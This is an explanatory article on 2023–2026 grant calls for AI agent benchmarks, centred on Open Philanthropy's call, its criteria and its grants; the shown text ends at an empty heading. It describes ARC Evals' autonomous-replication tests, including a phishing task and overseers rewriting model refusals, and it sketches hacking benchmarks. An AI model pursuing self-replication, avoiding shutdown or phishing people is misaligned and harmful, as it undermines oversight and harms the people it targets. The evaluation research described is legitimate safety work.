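# Grant calls for AI agent benchmarks and agent safety research, 2023–2026

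## Agents, benchmarks and grant calls before November 2023

A grant call, or request for proposals, is a funder's public invitation to apply for money for a stated kind of work. From late 2023, foundations, AI companies and governments published a series of grant calls on AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. The early calls mostly funded tests of what agents can do. Later calls funded work on monitoring agents, securing them against attack and studying what happens when many of them interact.

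The first of that money came from a call that Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, opened in November 2023. Open Philanthropy described a disagreement among experts that had motivated the call. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others thought LLMs would change a few sectors modestly and then run into fundamental limits. The tests available then could not settle the disagreement, mainly because most of them did not involve agents.

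### How an LLM agent works

An LLM takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot open a file or press a button on a web page. An LLM agent combines the model with a program, called the scaffold, that repeatedly carries out the action the model chooses and returns the result to it. The scaffold also gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and keeps a history of what has happened.

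Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, published part of a run in which the loop is easy to follow. They worked at ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, and their agent joined Anthropic's model Claude to a scaffold that could run commands on a Linux machine. The goal was to make sure that a certain program would restart within five minutes if the machine rebooted or the program crashed. (The program was a stand-in for the agent's own scaffold.)

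The model first installed cron, a utility that runs commands on a schedule, and added a line to run a restart script every five minutes. It then wrote the script, but it had not looked up where the program was and guessed the wrong location. The command returned no output, and nothing flagged the mistake. Next, the model wrote that it would test the script by stopping the program, but the command it issued was not available on the machine. After this error, it issued a different command, which would find the program's process number and use it to stop the program. If the real scaffold had been running on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down.

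On each turn of the loop, the model receives the goal and a record of earlier actions and results, may write out some reasoning, and names the next action. *ReAct* (2022) introduced this mix of written reasoning and actions by adding language to the set of things an agent can do.

A chatbot given the same request would have written some instructions and stopped. Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy's announcement of its call, described the difference as "executing plans, rather than merely creating them". This ability makes agents both more useful and more dangerous. A chatbot can draft a short program or advise a thief on stealing an identity, while a capable agent could also test and fix the program or carry out the theft. An agent's wrong guess has already affected the machine when the next step begins, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until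 a person acts on it.

### What an agent benchmark contains

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing systems. An agent benchmark needs a set of tasks, an interactive environment for attempting them, a scoring procedure, and results for at least one baseline agent. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) supplied all of these for everyday work on the web.

WebArena consists of working websites that a tester hosts privately: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store, along with a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The sites contain data from real ones, and scripts reset them to the same starting state so that different laboratories can run the same test. One of the 812 tasks is to plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and add it to a file in a software project. The agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, place them on the map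 and then edit the right file. A short program scores the task by checking the file, regardless of the order of the agent's clicks. For tasks that end in an answer, the scorer compares the answer with a reference, in some cases using GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same.

The best baseline agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of them. Researchers need figures like these to tell whether a test is too hard or some of its tasks are broken.

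The baseline results also show that a score measures the model and its scaffold together. Zhou and colleagues at first told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, since a few were. It wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70%. Removing only that instruction raised the same model's score to 14.41%.

Question sets don't test any of this. The best known in 2023 was MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them practice questions for examinations. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it. The model only picks an option, so MMLU doesn't test whether it would detect a failed command and try another. MMLU was also close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) put GPT-4 at 86.4%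 on MMLU, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts. On GLUE, an older set of language tests, models had passed the human score within a year.

A test that uses tasks instead of questions can still be a poor test. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. A benchmark can fall short because a system without the ability scores well, or because a system with the ability scores badly. The agent tests of 2023 had both problems.

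### The agent tests of 2023

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) came out in June 2023, a month before WebArena. The team collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and paid people to demonstrate them. Agents are tested on saved pages, so they cannot take a wrong turn and recover. At each step the agent predicts one action, which is scored against the human demonstrator's action. The best systems got about half the steps right in the easiest setting, but no system got every step right in more than 7.1% of tasks.

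Some of that shortfall came from the scoring. *ScribeAgent* (2024), a later paper on a web agent, reported that Mind2Web's scorer marks an agent wrong for choosing an element that does the same job but sits deeper in the page's code. The scorer also treats typing into a text box as the correct first step, whereas ScribeAgent clicks on the box first. WebArena avoids this problem by checking the final result, but that requires building and maintaining whole websites.

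*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux command line, a database, a card game, household chores in a text simulation, a simulated shop and an adapted version of Mind2Web. GPT-4 led in six of the eight. Its overall score was 4.01, against 0.96 for the best openly available model. To calculate these scores, Liu and colleagues divided a model's score in each environment by the average for all the models they tested, then took the mean of the eight results. GPT-4 therefore scored roughly four times the average of the tested models, but the 4.01 does not show what share of the tasks it could complete.

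In the lateral-thinking puzzles, 82.5% of runs ended because the agent ran out of turns or began to repeat itself. In the database tasks, 53.3% ended because the model's output broke the required format and the model got no second try. A low database score may therefore reflect poor formatting as much as poor data analysis.

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) set tasks closer to professional work. An agent receives a dataset and a description of a problem and has to build a machine-learning model that performs well on it. In the paper's revised version of April 2024, the best agent succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, ranging from 100% on older, well-known datasets to 0% on some recent contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Some of that 100% could be memory, since solutions to the old problems had circulated for years, while the recent contests may postdate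 the model's training. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) later argued in *FML-bench* that tests of machine-learning agents mostly score the final result and its cost and overlook how an agent goes about research.

GAIA is dated 23 November 2023, thirteen days after Open Philanthropy's announcement. Mialon and colleagues wrote 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious, such as finding a clinical trial's enrolment figure on a government website, or adding up a restaurant chain's food sales from a spreadsheet, excluding drinks. Each question has one short answer, so it is easy to score. People got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later published runs in which an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of the public questions correctly. GAIA requires no action on a website beyond clicking, so even a perfect score would not show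 that an agent can upload files, post comments or book meetings. Mialon and colleagues left those tasks to future work, partly to avoid spamming real sites.

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals instead designed their twelve tasks to test how far agents were from "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to earn money, buy computing power with it, install copies of themselves on new machines and change course when a plan fails. The tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to stealing a student's login with a phishing email. (The student had agreed, and staff intercepted the emails.) When a model refused, an overseer rewrote the refusal as a willingness to plan and let the run continue, because this was a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do.

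Four agents each attempted all twelve tasks, and people graded each run as complete, partial or failed. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, and the best agent completed four tasks. In the phishing run that Kinniment and colleagues describe at length, the agent researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and got stuck trying to find a host for it.

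Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents they tested were far from being able to replicate on their own. The tasks were easier than replication, so failure was good evidence that the agents lacked the larger ability, while success would have proved much less. The result applied only to those four agents. Better scaffolds, further training or a larger model could each change it, and they said outright that their tests could not rule out the ability in the next generation of models.

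Other tests from this period were narrower. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) lists API-Bank, which tests the use of software tools, and GentBench, which uses complex tasks to push a model to use such tools. A second survey, *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), covers WebArena and the ARC Evals tasks but still describes the testing of LLMs as agents as "in its infancy".

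Nearly all of these benchmarks left out long tasks with serious consequences. The students in the WebArena study needed 110 seconds per task on average, and GAIA's questions take a person between about 6 and 17 minutes. Few jobs consist of tasks that short. Open Philanthropy argued that this limited the benchmarks' use for forecasting, because even if the next generation of agents did such tasks perfectly, it would still not be obvious how close they were to doing more consequential ones. It had even less confidence in games, since there is no agreement on what skill at a game implies about ability in the real world. The ARC Evals suite came closest to filling the gap, but it had only a few hard tasks and a handful of runs.

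### How a grant call works

Support for the 2023 tests came from various sources. Zhou and colleagues thank the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, for computing resources; the US Air Force Research Laboratory for research sponsorship; and Amazon's AWS AI for a gift. They mention no call for agent benchmarks.

A funder opens a grant call by publishing criteria that cover the kind of work it wants, what it will not pay for, who may apply and roughly how much money is available. In many calls, applicants then submit an expression of interest, a short application that the funder screens before asking for a full proposal with a plan and a budget. Staff, outside reviewers or both assess the proposals before the funder makes its awards. Some funders set a deadline and compare all the applications together. Others decide as applications arrive, as Open Philanthropy did with its November 2023 call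 for benchmarks of consequential real-world tasks.

An unsolicited grant starts instead with a researcher who has an idea and looks for someone to fund it. Under a contract, the funder buys a specified product and can hold the supplier to the specification, whereas a grant supports a project whose outcome is uncertain. With a bounty, the funder announces a price and pays it on delivery for each piece of work that meets a standard. A prize goes to the best entry once the work is done, and the losers bear their own costs.

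Developers of an agent benchmark have to build the environment, pay people to attempt the tasks and buy model access for baseline runs before they have any results to show. A bounty paid on completion can work for a single task, but a university group that wants to build something on the scale of WebArena needs most of the money in advance, which a grant can provide.

Three kinds of funder enter this field, for different reasons. One is foundations, which have no models to sell. Open Philanthropy said it hoped harder tests would bring experts closer to agreement and give policymakers advance notice if agents were about to outperform people or become dangerous. A foundation that already funds work on AI risk can also use the results to decide where its next grants should go.

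AI companies need to know where their agents fail, for both commercial and safety reasons. OpenAI gave ARC Evals an early version of GPT-4 to test and discussed the findings in the safety report it published with the model. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, includes agent tasks. A company that pays outsiders to build tests, whether alone or through an industry fund, gets measurements that customers and regulators may trust more than its own. It also has a stake in which tests become standard, because those tests will be used to rank its products.

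Governments cannot rely on developers alone for evidence when deciding what to regulate, buy and defend against. Agent tests give them a way to check developers' claims. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, adopted METR's task standard, a common format that lets research groups share agent tasks.

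## Open Philanthropy's November 2023 call for agent benchmarks

The call ran from 10 November 2023 to 26 July 2024, and Open Philanthropy made $25 million in grants through it. The funder wanted benchmarks whose results would shift the views of people who disagreed about the near future of agents. High scores should make a sceptic more open to the idea that agents could soon automate large parts of important professions, while low scores should make someone who feared an imminent catastrophe worry less for the time being.

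### Why existing tests could not settle the disagreement

Open Philanthropy cited conflicting views on AI progress. OpenAI had written that AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence.

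The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise from late 2022, shows why the usual benchmarks did not help resolve disagreements about AI risk. It brought forecasters and subject experts together to debate the chance of catastrophe. The most worried third of participants gave a median estimate of 7.5% for the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best systems of 2030 to score about 87% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and about 89% on MMLU. Because their predictions matched, the actual scores would give neither group a reason to move towards the other's view.

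In a follow-up project, the camps did disagree about whether ARC Evals or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that the best models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group's median forecast was 28.3%, and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics also expected to become more worried if a group reached that conclusion. Open Philanthropy called this preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests can change minds. The evidence is weak because people were predicting their own reactions, and they might find reasons to dismiss the result when it came.

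Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to be able to extrapolate from the new benchmarks to very large effects. Its examples were agents that replace people in professions employing a large share of the workforce, that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, or that greatly speed up research, especially on AI. It argued that very strict controls, perhaps even a worldwide ban on developing the most advanced models, could be justified if agents were about to outperform people at everything, but would be a huge overreach if the sceptics were right.

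### The terms

Grants were to range from $300,000 to $3 million and last six months to two years. Open Philanthropy expected most teams to have one to ten people. Academics, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies could apply, although a grant to a company would be restricted to the project and might take longer to arrange. The money could pay for staff, contractors, office costs and the use of commercial models. Universities could take no more than 10% for overheads.

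Anthropic agreed to give grantees free access to its latest released model. OpenAI offered to consider higher usage limits and non-standard forms of access, but grantees would have to pay for their usage.

In April 2024 Open Philanthropy replaced its application form with an expression of interest of at most 300 words. It aimed to respond within two weeks, typically aimed to take six weeks to investigate a proposal further, and expected payment to take another four to six weeks after approval. On that schedule, a successful applicant would wait about three months for the money.

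### The three criteria

Open Philanthropy gave priority to benchmarks with construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale of performance. It called these the "three Cs".

The call explained construct validity with the example of measuring well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. An unhappy person might report being satisfied because that seems the acceptable answer, so a high score would not show high well-being. The benchmarks in this call were meant to measure how much agents would affect the real world in the near future, which is harder to measure than a skill. A benchmark could accurately measure whether an agent can do an accountant's tasks and still mislead about its impact, for instance because accounting firms are slow to adopt it.

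Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions, or from real crimes such as identity theft, with as few departures from the real setting as possible. It had doubts about games and would fund a game-based benchmark only if the applicants made a strong case for it. The slides for its 29 November 2023 webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, give WebShop, a simulated online shop, as a good example of construct validity. WebShop's developers measured how well performance in the simulation carried over to real sites.

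Realistic tasks narrow the gap between benchmark results and real-world performance but don't close it. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, said that benchmarks still consistently overestimate real-world performance because their tasks are clean and contained, while real work is messy.

Open Philanthropy considered a benchmark consequential only if a wide range of researchers would expect an agent that could do its hardest tasks to have a massive economic impact or pose massive risks. The most extreme example in the call came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had proposed telling an AI system to make a million dollars. Open Philanthropy set a lower minimum of at least one task that would take a typical expert in a common and well-paid profession a few hours or more. That was similar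 to the tasks planned under Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which would take an expert about two to eight hours, and far above WebArena's average of 110 seconds. Most tasks in a benchmark could be shorter, and Open Philanthropy could also fund some benchmarks that didn't meet the minimum. Cotra recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that much of her guidance to applicants was to make their tasks harder: "Even if you think your tasks are hard enough, they're probably not hard enough."

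A continuous scale means that scores rise fairly steadily as agents improve. Without one, a benchmark gives no warning: agents fail everything for a year, and then a new model passes most of it. This had already happened with question sets. Scores on MATH went from about 5% in 2021 to over 50% by the middle of 2022, while forecasters in 2021 had expected that to take until 2025. Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how to prevent such jumps, but it offered some ideas:

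- Give partial credit. The ARC Evals team's three grades were coarse for the harder tasks, on which an agent took hundreds of actions. Experts could instead rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came, or testers could count how often a person had to step in and help. They could also start the agent from a half-finished task and see whether it completes the rest.
- Include tasks of many sizes. A software benchmark could run from changing one feature in a small program to reorganising the code of a large one. Designers could also turn the steps of a long task into short ones. The phishing task from ARC Evals would yield separate tasks for researching a person online, writing the email and copying a login page.
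- Choose tasks with a natural measure. In most MLAgentBench tasks the agent has to improve a smaller model or another piece of software, and there is often no obvious limit to how much better it can get.

### What Open Philanthropy would give up for them

Open Philanthropy also wanted benchmarks to be cheap, objectively scored, exactly reproducible and large, but it expected these qualities to conflict with the three criteria, which took priority. It would accept a single task that took hours and cost thousands of dollars to run, grading by human judgement, and results that varied between runs of the same agent. Ten or twenty tasks would be enough, compared with WebArena's 812.

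One example task in the call is to prepare a nice meal for four people, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and within two hours. The agent would have to order the ingredients online, hire a cook through another website and tell the cook what to do and in what order. No program can check whether the meal was nice, and a different cook might produce a different result. Open Philanthropy said it was excited about tasks of this kind even if that meant losing some rigour.

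This is in tension with the continuous scale. In a benchmark of ten tasks that an agent either passes or fails, each task is worth ten percentage points, so small improvements don't show up. Partial credit helps, but on long and open-ended tasks it usually depends on human judgement, and people who disagree about AI can disagree about the grading too. In the ARC Evals phishing task, someone had to decide whether a fake login page was convincing enough to fool its target. This problem is especially serious for a benchmark meant to bring two camps together, because each camp has a reason to contest a score it doesn't like.

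### Judging a proposed benchmark

Suppose a university team proposes twenty hacking tasks. The webinar slides suggested tasks ranging from SQL injection to discovering new zero-day attacks. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a badly written website, and the site runs them. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. The team plans to put copies of real programs on private machines, give the agent a command line and ask it to read a protected file on each machine.

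The proposal has some construct validity because both security testers and criminals do this work, but its use of copies is a weakness. If the team takes its easier tasks from public training exercises, an agent might pass by recalling published solutions. Open Philanthropy put less emphasis on this problem than on realism, but noted that it would be serious. A private machine also has no staff watching for intruders, so the agent could try thousands of attacks without anyone locking it out. Either problem could be a fair reason to dismiss a high score. The team could respond by writing new tasks and adding the alarms that a real company would have.

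The hardest tasks determine whether the set is consequential. An expert can carry out a simple SQL injection in minutes, so a perfect score on twenty of them would be little evidence that an agent could cause large-scale harm. Finding an unknown flaw, or zero-day, in widely used software is far harder, and an agent that did so reliably could help its user break into a great many computers. If the team dropped the zero-day tasks to save money, the proposal would lose its main strength.

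The scale needs the most work. If half the tasks are simple injections, half are zero-days and the agent can only pass or fail, scores could stay at 50% for a long time and then jump. The team should add tasks in between, such as attacking a program through a publicly known flaw that has no published working exploit. It could also give an agent some credit for locating the faulty code and more for making the program crash, even if the agent never reads the file.

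The zero-day tasks would have no answer key, because nobody would have found the flaws yet, so an expert would have to check every claim. After the makers fixed a flaw, nobody could repeat the test in the same form. Open Philanthropy was willing to accept these problems, but it required the team to report results for at least one baseline agent.

### What was ineligible

Open Philanthropy would not fund:

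- better designs for agents, tested on existing benchmarks, such as ReAct
- benchmarks that put questions to a model without a scaffold, such as MMLU
- tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests when someone uses a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) or a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads)
- tests of a model's alignment, values, ethics or fairness, where alignment means roughly that a system pursues the goals its developers intend
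- useful applications of LLMs, such as tools for doctors or better translation
- broader studies of the effects of LLMs, such as randomised trials and surveys of experts.

Whether the ban on question sets applied depended on how a team ran the test. New mathematics problems were eligible if the baseline was an agent that could, for example, write and run code while solving them. Open Philanthropy first explicitly excluded refusal tests, alignment tests and useful applications in an update of 28 April 2024, but the webinar slides from November 2023 had already listed tests of misalignment and jailbreaks as out of scope.

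These exclusions limited the call to capability rather than safe behaviour. Suppose one agent could break into a company's network but refuses every request to do so, while another agrees to every request but doesn't know how. A refusal test would rank the first agent as safer, but the same agent would score higher on the kind of benchmark Open Philanthropy wanted, which was meant to measure how well agents perform "when they don't refuse the request". A high score shows what harm is possible if someone gets past the refusals or if the agent comes to pursue a harmful goal itself, but not how likely either is. A low score is more reassuring, provided the testers gave the agent a good scaffold, because an agent that can't do something isn't dangerous in that respect, even if it is willing.

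Some researchers had objected that resistance to manipulation is part of real-world ability, because a product that strangers can trick is hard to sell. Open Philanthropy found this plausible. It was willing to fund tasks that require this resistance among other skills, such as making money by trading cryptocurrency online, but it did not want to measure resistance separately.

On the same day, Open Philanthropy opened a companion request for proposals for broader studies of LLMs' real-world impacts. These included randomised trials of whether LLMs make workers more productive, polls about how people use them, interviews with companies that deploy agents, and expert forecasts. The call closed on 3 May 2024 after $2 million in grants. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it had drawn much less interest than the benchmark call because good measures other than benchmarks were hard to find. About half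 the money, $1,071,000 over two years, went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a panel of AI experts, which it launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the panel's first results, from 339 experts. On average, they gave a 23% chance that AI progress up to 2030 would be rapid and a 28% chance that AI would stay close to its current level. Disagreement between experts, which had prompted both calls, accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

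### The survey on speeding up AI

Measuring agents could also make them improve faster. A good benchmark can reveal commercial uses, attract investment, and help researchers find out which changes to a model work. Cotra expected the work she wanted to fund to bring superhuman AI somewhat sooner, but she thought this harm was smaller than the benefit of timely warnings and precautions based on what models can do.

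Before opening the calls, Cotra checked whether others in her field agreed. She was worried about the unilateralist's curse: when any one of many people can take a risky step alone, the person who takes it tends to be the one most optimistic about it, even if most of the others think it harmful. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) reports the results. She chose 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI and had probably thought about the dangers of sharing information on AI capabilities. She tried to cover the main groups and schools of thought, including academics, AI company staff and policy specialists, and favoured people with independent opinions.

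Thirty of the 47 replied. When asked whether the plan would do more good than harm, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Nobody chose the most negative answer. The respondents' first instincts were more mixed, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 people asked would still have been in favour. The choice of sample is a bigger weakness than the missing replies. One commenter argued that an independent party should have run the survey, since Cotra had influence over funding in the respondents' field and their answers were not anonymous. Her husband, Paul Christiano, was among those who replied. She had also told people to ignore what else the money and her time could have achieved. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most favourable respondents, thought there was about a 50% chance that she had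 something better to do.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, answered that he had no idea. He accepted that people need to see what AI systems can do, but he thought there was a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. He also saw no workable plan for responding when a test revealed a dangerous ability. He would rather have seen the effort go into hard limits on AI capabilities and into alternatives to the current approach.

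Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive but said it depended on how much research into more capable agents the money would pay for or encourage. A $5 million training run on a large variety of games seemed bad to him, but smaller runs that adapted an existing model for under $1 million or so were probably worth it. The call's exclusion of better agent designs partly addressed his concern but not Soares's, since a call for benchmarks cannot ensure that anyone acts on the scores.

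### Conflicts of interest and grants to agent builders

The call also disclosed a conflict of interest. Cotra was married to Christiano, who had founded and used to run the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team called ARC Evals. Because of the marriage, Cotra had ruled out an application from ARC Evals. By the time the call was updated in April 2024, Christiano no longer worked at either organisation. Open Philanthropy named METR's tasks as an example of what it would fund, and the April 2024 update added links to METR's resources for designing tasks. Beth Barnes, who led METR, commented on a draft of the call. Although METR couldn't receive money from the call, applicants had a reason to follow its methods. Cotra later joined METR's technical staff, as Robert Wiblin noted when he published his interview with her for 80,000 Hours.

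A different complaint appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 July 2024, two weeks before the call closed. The user defun (2024) pointed out in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two grants had gone to professors who also develop agents. Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton had received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark, and his public profile described his goal as building intelligent agents. Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon had received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office tasks. He also co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source software agent then called OpenDevin.

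Max Nadeau, who helped draft the call, said at the webinar that grantees would need to put some effort into building a capable agent, because a weak one would understate what existing models can do. He expected most of the work to go into measurement.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied on the forum, argued that it can be right to pay someone for useful work even if they also do harmful work. He saw a danger that the money would subsidise the harmful work, but noted that with a benchmark the funder can easily tell whether the grantee has delivered. He thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category, since some capabilities work does a lot of good and some does a lot of harm. He expected that a new benchmark would probably just replace one of similar quality as a target for developers, but might add to people's understanding of what was happening. He was still mildly sceptical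 of the grants because he suspected that most such projects turn out underwhelming.

Someone then asked Cotton-Barratt whether the amounts seemed reasonable, comparing them with a six-month contract of about $100,000 that the research group Epoch AI was offering for someone to lead a mathematics benchmark. He thought the grants looked high at first sight but were normal for academia. Another commenter judged them by how many academics they would draw into AI safety, and thought $1.5 million was probably too much for one extra person but almost certainly worth it for ten. A third thought the Carnegie Mellon grant looked like direct funding for OpenDevin and asked for more transparency.

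The published purpose of that grant was a benchmark, so the claim about direct funding goes further than the evidence. The broader worry is harder to dismiss, because Open Philanthropy required baseline results from a working agent, and people who build agents are well placed to produce them. Narasimhan had co-written ReAct, the call's example of a project it would not fund, and Neubig had co-written WebArena, an example of one it would. Even when an eligibility rule restricts what a grant pays for, a professor can use what they learn from the project about agents' failures to build a better agent.

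## Benchmarks of office work, software and research paid for in 2024

At least 20 projects received money through the November 2023 call. The table, based on grant notices from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, groups them by subject. The last row is a follow-up grant to Daniel Kang, who leads one of the hacking projects.

| Group | Recipient and lead | What the project tests | Amount | Award date | Source |
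|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | FutureHouse | Biology research and development | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Research | Center for Open Science (Brian Nosek, Tim Errington) | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Research | Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research and development | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
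| Research | Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | Ideas for machine-learning research | $880,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Research | Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research and development | $863,143 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Research | Boston University (Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster) | Academic machine-learning research | $756,396 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Research | University of Oxford (Jakob Foerster) | Replicating papers in computational science and engineering | $622,167 | September 2024 | Good Ventures |
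| Research | Matthew Kenney | Speeding up AI research and development | $397,350 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Hacking | Stanford University (Percy Liang) | Cyberattack skills | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Hacking | New York University (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Hacking | University of Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | Cybersecurity skills | $1,721,079 | – | Good Ventures |
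| Hacking | University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Hacking tasks | $800,000 | January 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Hacking | Straumli (Paul Bricman) | Cyberattack skills | $400,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Office and professional work | Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Office and professional work | Carnegie Mellon University (Graham Neubig) | Web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants | $547,452 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
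| Office and professional work | Cambridge in America (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke) | Data science | $517,693 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Office and professional work | University of Minnesota (Dongyeop Kang) | Legal tasks | $74,132 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Office and professional work | Harmony Intelligence | Making money without supervision | $54,270 | June 2024 | Good Ventures |
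| Other | ETH Zürich (Florian Tramèr) | Defeating published defences against attacks | $130,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Other | Forecasting Research Institute, with Jacob Steinhardt's lab | Forecasting | $100,000 | – | Good Ventures |
| Follow-up | Daniel Kang | Hacking tasks | $265,000 | April 2025 | Good Ventures |

The 20 initial grants total $19,622,402, about $5.4 million less than the $25 million Open Philanthropy reported when the call closed. Some of the difference may be grants whose notices don't mention the call. For example, one version of the notice for Hashimoto's grant omits it, while the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* attributes the grant to the call. Some amounts may also have changed after the award; Good Ventures updated the figure for Harmony Intelligence in June 2025.

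### How the money divided

Research projects received 47% of the $19.6 million, and hacking projects received 40%. Projects on office and professional work, including software, received 11%, and the two remaining projects received about 1%.

This is a small share for ordinary jobs, given that the call began from a disagreement about whether agents would soon outperform professionals at nearly everything. The missing $5.4 million probably doesn't change the order. Even if all of it had gone to office and professional work, that group would have had about $7.6 million, slightly less than the $7.9 million for hacking. But Open Philanthropy could choose only among the proposals it received, so the split may partly reflect what researchers wanted to build.

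Five of the research grants, worth $3.9 million together, concerned AI research itself, which Open Philanthropy had singled out in the call.

The two largest grants, to FutureHouse and to Liang's group at Stanford, were each just under the $3 million maximum and together made up 30% of the total. Four grants were below the expected minimum of $300,000. The smallest went to Harmony Intelligence for a public benchmark of how well agents make money on their own. This is close to the test that Suleyman had proposed and that Open Philanthropy had cited as extremely consequential.

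### Office, software and professional work

Neubig's project at Carnegie Mellon covered three occupations. Software engineering alone would be a poor guide to office work in general, because programmers and agents can often check a result by running the code. A manager's or an accountant's task may depend on information that colleagues have and on incomplete instructions.

The subtitle of Carnegie Mellon's benchmark TheAgentCompany, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Consequential Real World Tasks*, repeats the subject of the call almost word for word. Neubig had co-written WebArena, whose tasks were far shorter than the hardest ones requested in the call.

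Narasimhan's software benchmark received nearly twice as much money as Neubig's, although it covered only one occupation. The Cambridge data science project had two years of funding from July 2024. Data science suits a test with a continuous scale because many of its tasks produce predictions that a scorer can compare with known outcomes. Other parts of the job, such as deciding which question the data can answer, are harder to score.

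In its call, Open Philanthropy named LegalBench, an existing set of legal tests, as an example of what it would not fund, because LegalBench puts questions directly to a model. The Minnesota project on legal work had to avoid this exclusion. A legal benchmark could qualify if an agent had to use tools to reach its answer, for example to search case files.

### Biology research and LAB-Bench

The worry about paying agent builders to test agents also applies to the largest grant. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that received $2.9 million over two years for biology benchmarks, aims to develop AI systems that do science partly on their own, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. It therefore has good reason to find out where agents fail at biology, but also a stake in how its own systems compare with others on the resulting tests.

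FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, a benchmark for biology research, is largely a set of questions, so it fits poorly with Open Philanthropy's request for tasks in an interactive environment. Open Philanthropy did allow question sets if the developers tested an agent on them. Asking a model biology questions without giving it tools tests what it remembers. An agent that can search papers and databases must also choose where to look and judge whether the results are reliable.

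Even when an agent takes the test, a question set is a limited measure of research ability. A biologist has to choose a problem, plan experiments, notice when one has gone wrong and decide what to do next. When a question has a known answer, someone else has already done much of that work. An agent with a low score is unlikely to be able to run a research project, since it cannot answer a working biologist's routine questions, but a high score would not show that an agent could run one.

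LAB-Bench is also weak on consequential tasks for the same reason. Answering many short questions correctly does not show that an agent can sustain one long piece of work. A question set does better than most agent benchmarks on the third criterion, a continuous scale, because each question is a small part of the total and modest improvements show up in the score. Scoring also requires no judgement about how close an agent came to succeeding.

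### Replicating research

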